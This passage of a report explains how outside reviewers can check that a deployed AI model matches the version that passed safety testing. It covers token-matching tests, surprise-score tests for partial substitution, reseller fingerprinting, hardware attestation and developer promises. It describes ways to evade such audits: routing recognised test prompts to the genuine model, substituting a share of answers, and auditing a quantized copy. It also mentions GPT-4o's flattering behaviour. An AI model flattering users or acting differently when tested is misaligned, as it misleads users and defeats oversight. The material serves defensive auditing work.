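An outsider without the weights can compare answers instead. Models generate text partly at random, so an unchanged model may answer the same question differently each time. Cai and colleagues tried to remove this randomness by making models always use the most probable word. Across 100 prompts, commercial services' answers still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models, probably because the hardware and software differed.

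Gao and colleagues therefore compare whole groups of answers. Their method counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word), then calculates:

distance = average match within group A + average match within group B − 2 × average match between the groups

If the same model produced both groups, the distance between them should be close to zero on average. In this invented example, a reviewer asks "My chest hurts. What should I do?" twice before launch and twice after, and each word counts as one token.

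| Version | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tested before launch | Please call your doctor | Please see your doctor |
| Public model | Please rest at home | Please stay at home |

The two answers from the checkpoint match in three positions, and so do the two from the public model. Each checkpoint answer matches each public model answer only in the word "Please". The distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4.

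To see whether chance could explain this, the reviewer regroups the four answers into new pairs and recalculates the distance. There are only three ways to pair them, and the two other than the real one each give a distance of −2. The real pairing gives the largest distance, but if the two versions didn't differ, that would still happen a third of the time, so the evidence is weak. With four answers from each version, there would be 35 possible groupings, and the real one would give the largest distance by chance less than 3% of the time.

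The test shows that the answers changed, but a person has to read them to see that the public model's advice is more dangerous. The test can also miss a difference if the reviewer chooses the wrong prompts or collects too few answers.

Gao and colleagues detected alterations such as quantization in a median of 77.4% of trials, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match Meta's published weights.

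The method works less well if a service uses a different model for only some of its answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from a quantized copy and the rest from the original, the test did no better than chance. A dishonest service could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and changing them regularly.

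### Newer tests of 2026

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, improves the detection of partial substitution. The auditor runs the model the service claims to use and scores how surprising each answer is, meaning how low a probability that model would have given those words. A service's ordinary settings, such as more random word choice, tend to shift all the scores together. The method corrects for that shift and counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above what is expected. Too high a count suggests that another model wrote some of the answers.

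The researchers simulated services that secretly replaced 10% of answers. With 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. But in one setting where the substitute was an older release of the same model, it never detected the substitution at 10% and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. This is a serious weakness for safety reviewers, who often need to distinguish closely related versions.

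The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead builds a reference fingerprint from each model's answers, and covers Claude and GPT models sold through resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found one reseller whose "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers resembling those of Qwen2.5-7B, a different company's model. The two models' scores on a set of hard science questions were about two percentage points apart, so a buyer checking that score alone could easily have missed the switch.

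Reference answers can reveal a dishonest reseller. But if the developer itself has changed the model, reference answers collected afterward will come from the new version, so the reviewer has to save answers from the original test to detect the change.

### Proof from secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software and data inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to link a safety test to later conversations:

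1. The developer loads the encrypted model into the protected area, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's material.
2. The hardware runs the test and signs a record linking the result to hashes of the model and the test. A public log stores the record.
3. When a user later sends a prompt, the hardware checks the hash of the loaded model against the log. The answer comes with a signed record linking it to the tested model.

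Attestation is much stronger evidence than a statistical comparison because it identifies the weights that produced a particular answer, but it doesn't show that the test was good. The parties also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation offers no protection if the developer controls the whole attestation system.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small, quantized Llama model on ordinary processors. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without the protection. Better hardware can remove most of this extra cost. Cai and colleagues used an Nvidia H100, a graphics chip with built-in protection, and lost less than 3% of total output when the chip handled 64 requests at once. But they also used a small model, and frontier models usually need many chips working together.

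The scheme allows a developer to audit a quantized copy of a model and then deploy the full model. The hardware can prove that the copy came from the full model, but not that both refuse the same requests.

Attestation can also cover the system around the weights. A Microsoft Azure service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The paper adds that Anthropic has published a technical approach to this kind of confidential computing. *IMMACULATE*, by Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), avoids special hardware. It requires a mathematical proof for a small, selected share of requests, which reduced the service's output by less than 1%.

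### What developers have promised

Giving outsiders the launch candidate would close much of the gap before release. OpenAI did so for o3, but in its November 2025 account of external testing, it described access to early checkpoints and did not promise every assessor the final version. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities before releasing the model the survey covered, so there was no earlier outside result to compare with the public version.

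Promises to retest a model after it changes are even weaker. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch, adding tests for flattery, and announcing even subtle updates. It also said it might let volunteers try some updates early. None of this gives outside reviewers a right to repeat their work. California's SB 53 doesn't either, though Ristea and Mavroudis describe it as requiring developers to disclose and justify "substantial" modifications.

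Continued access after launch has the firmest backing, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary agreements with the American institute include it.

Repeating a full review after every update would be slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and reviewing them all at the AEF-1 standard's 20 business days each would have taken 100 business days. A reviewer could instead save several hundred answers during the original test, ask the same questions after each update, and do a fuller review if the answers had shifted. This would take little effort, and it might well have caught GPT-4o's flattery if some of the questions had invited it. Detecting a rare failure would still take far more prompts.
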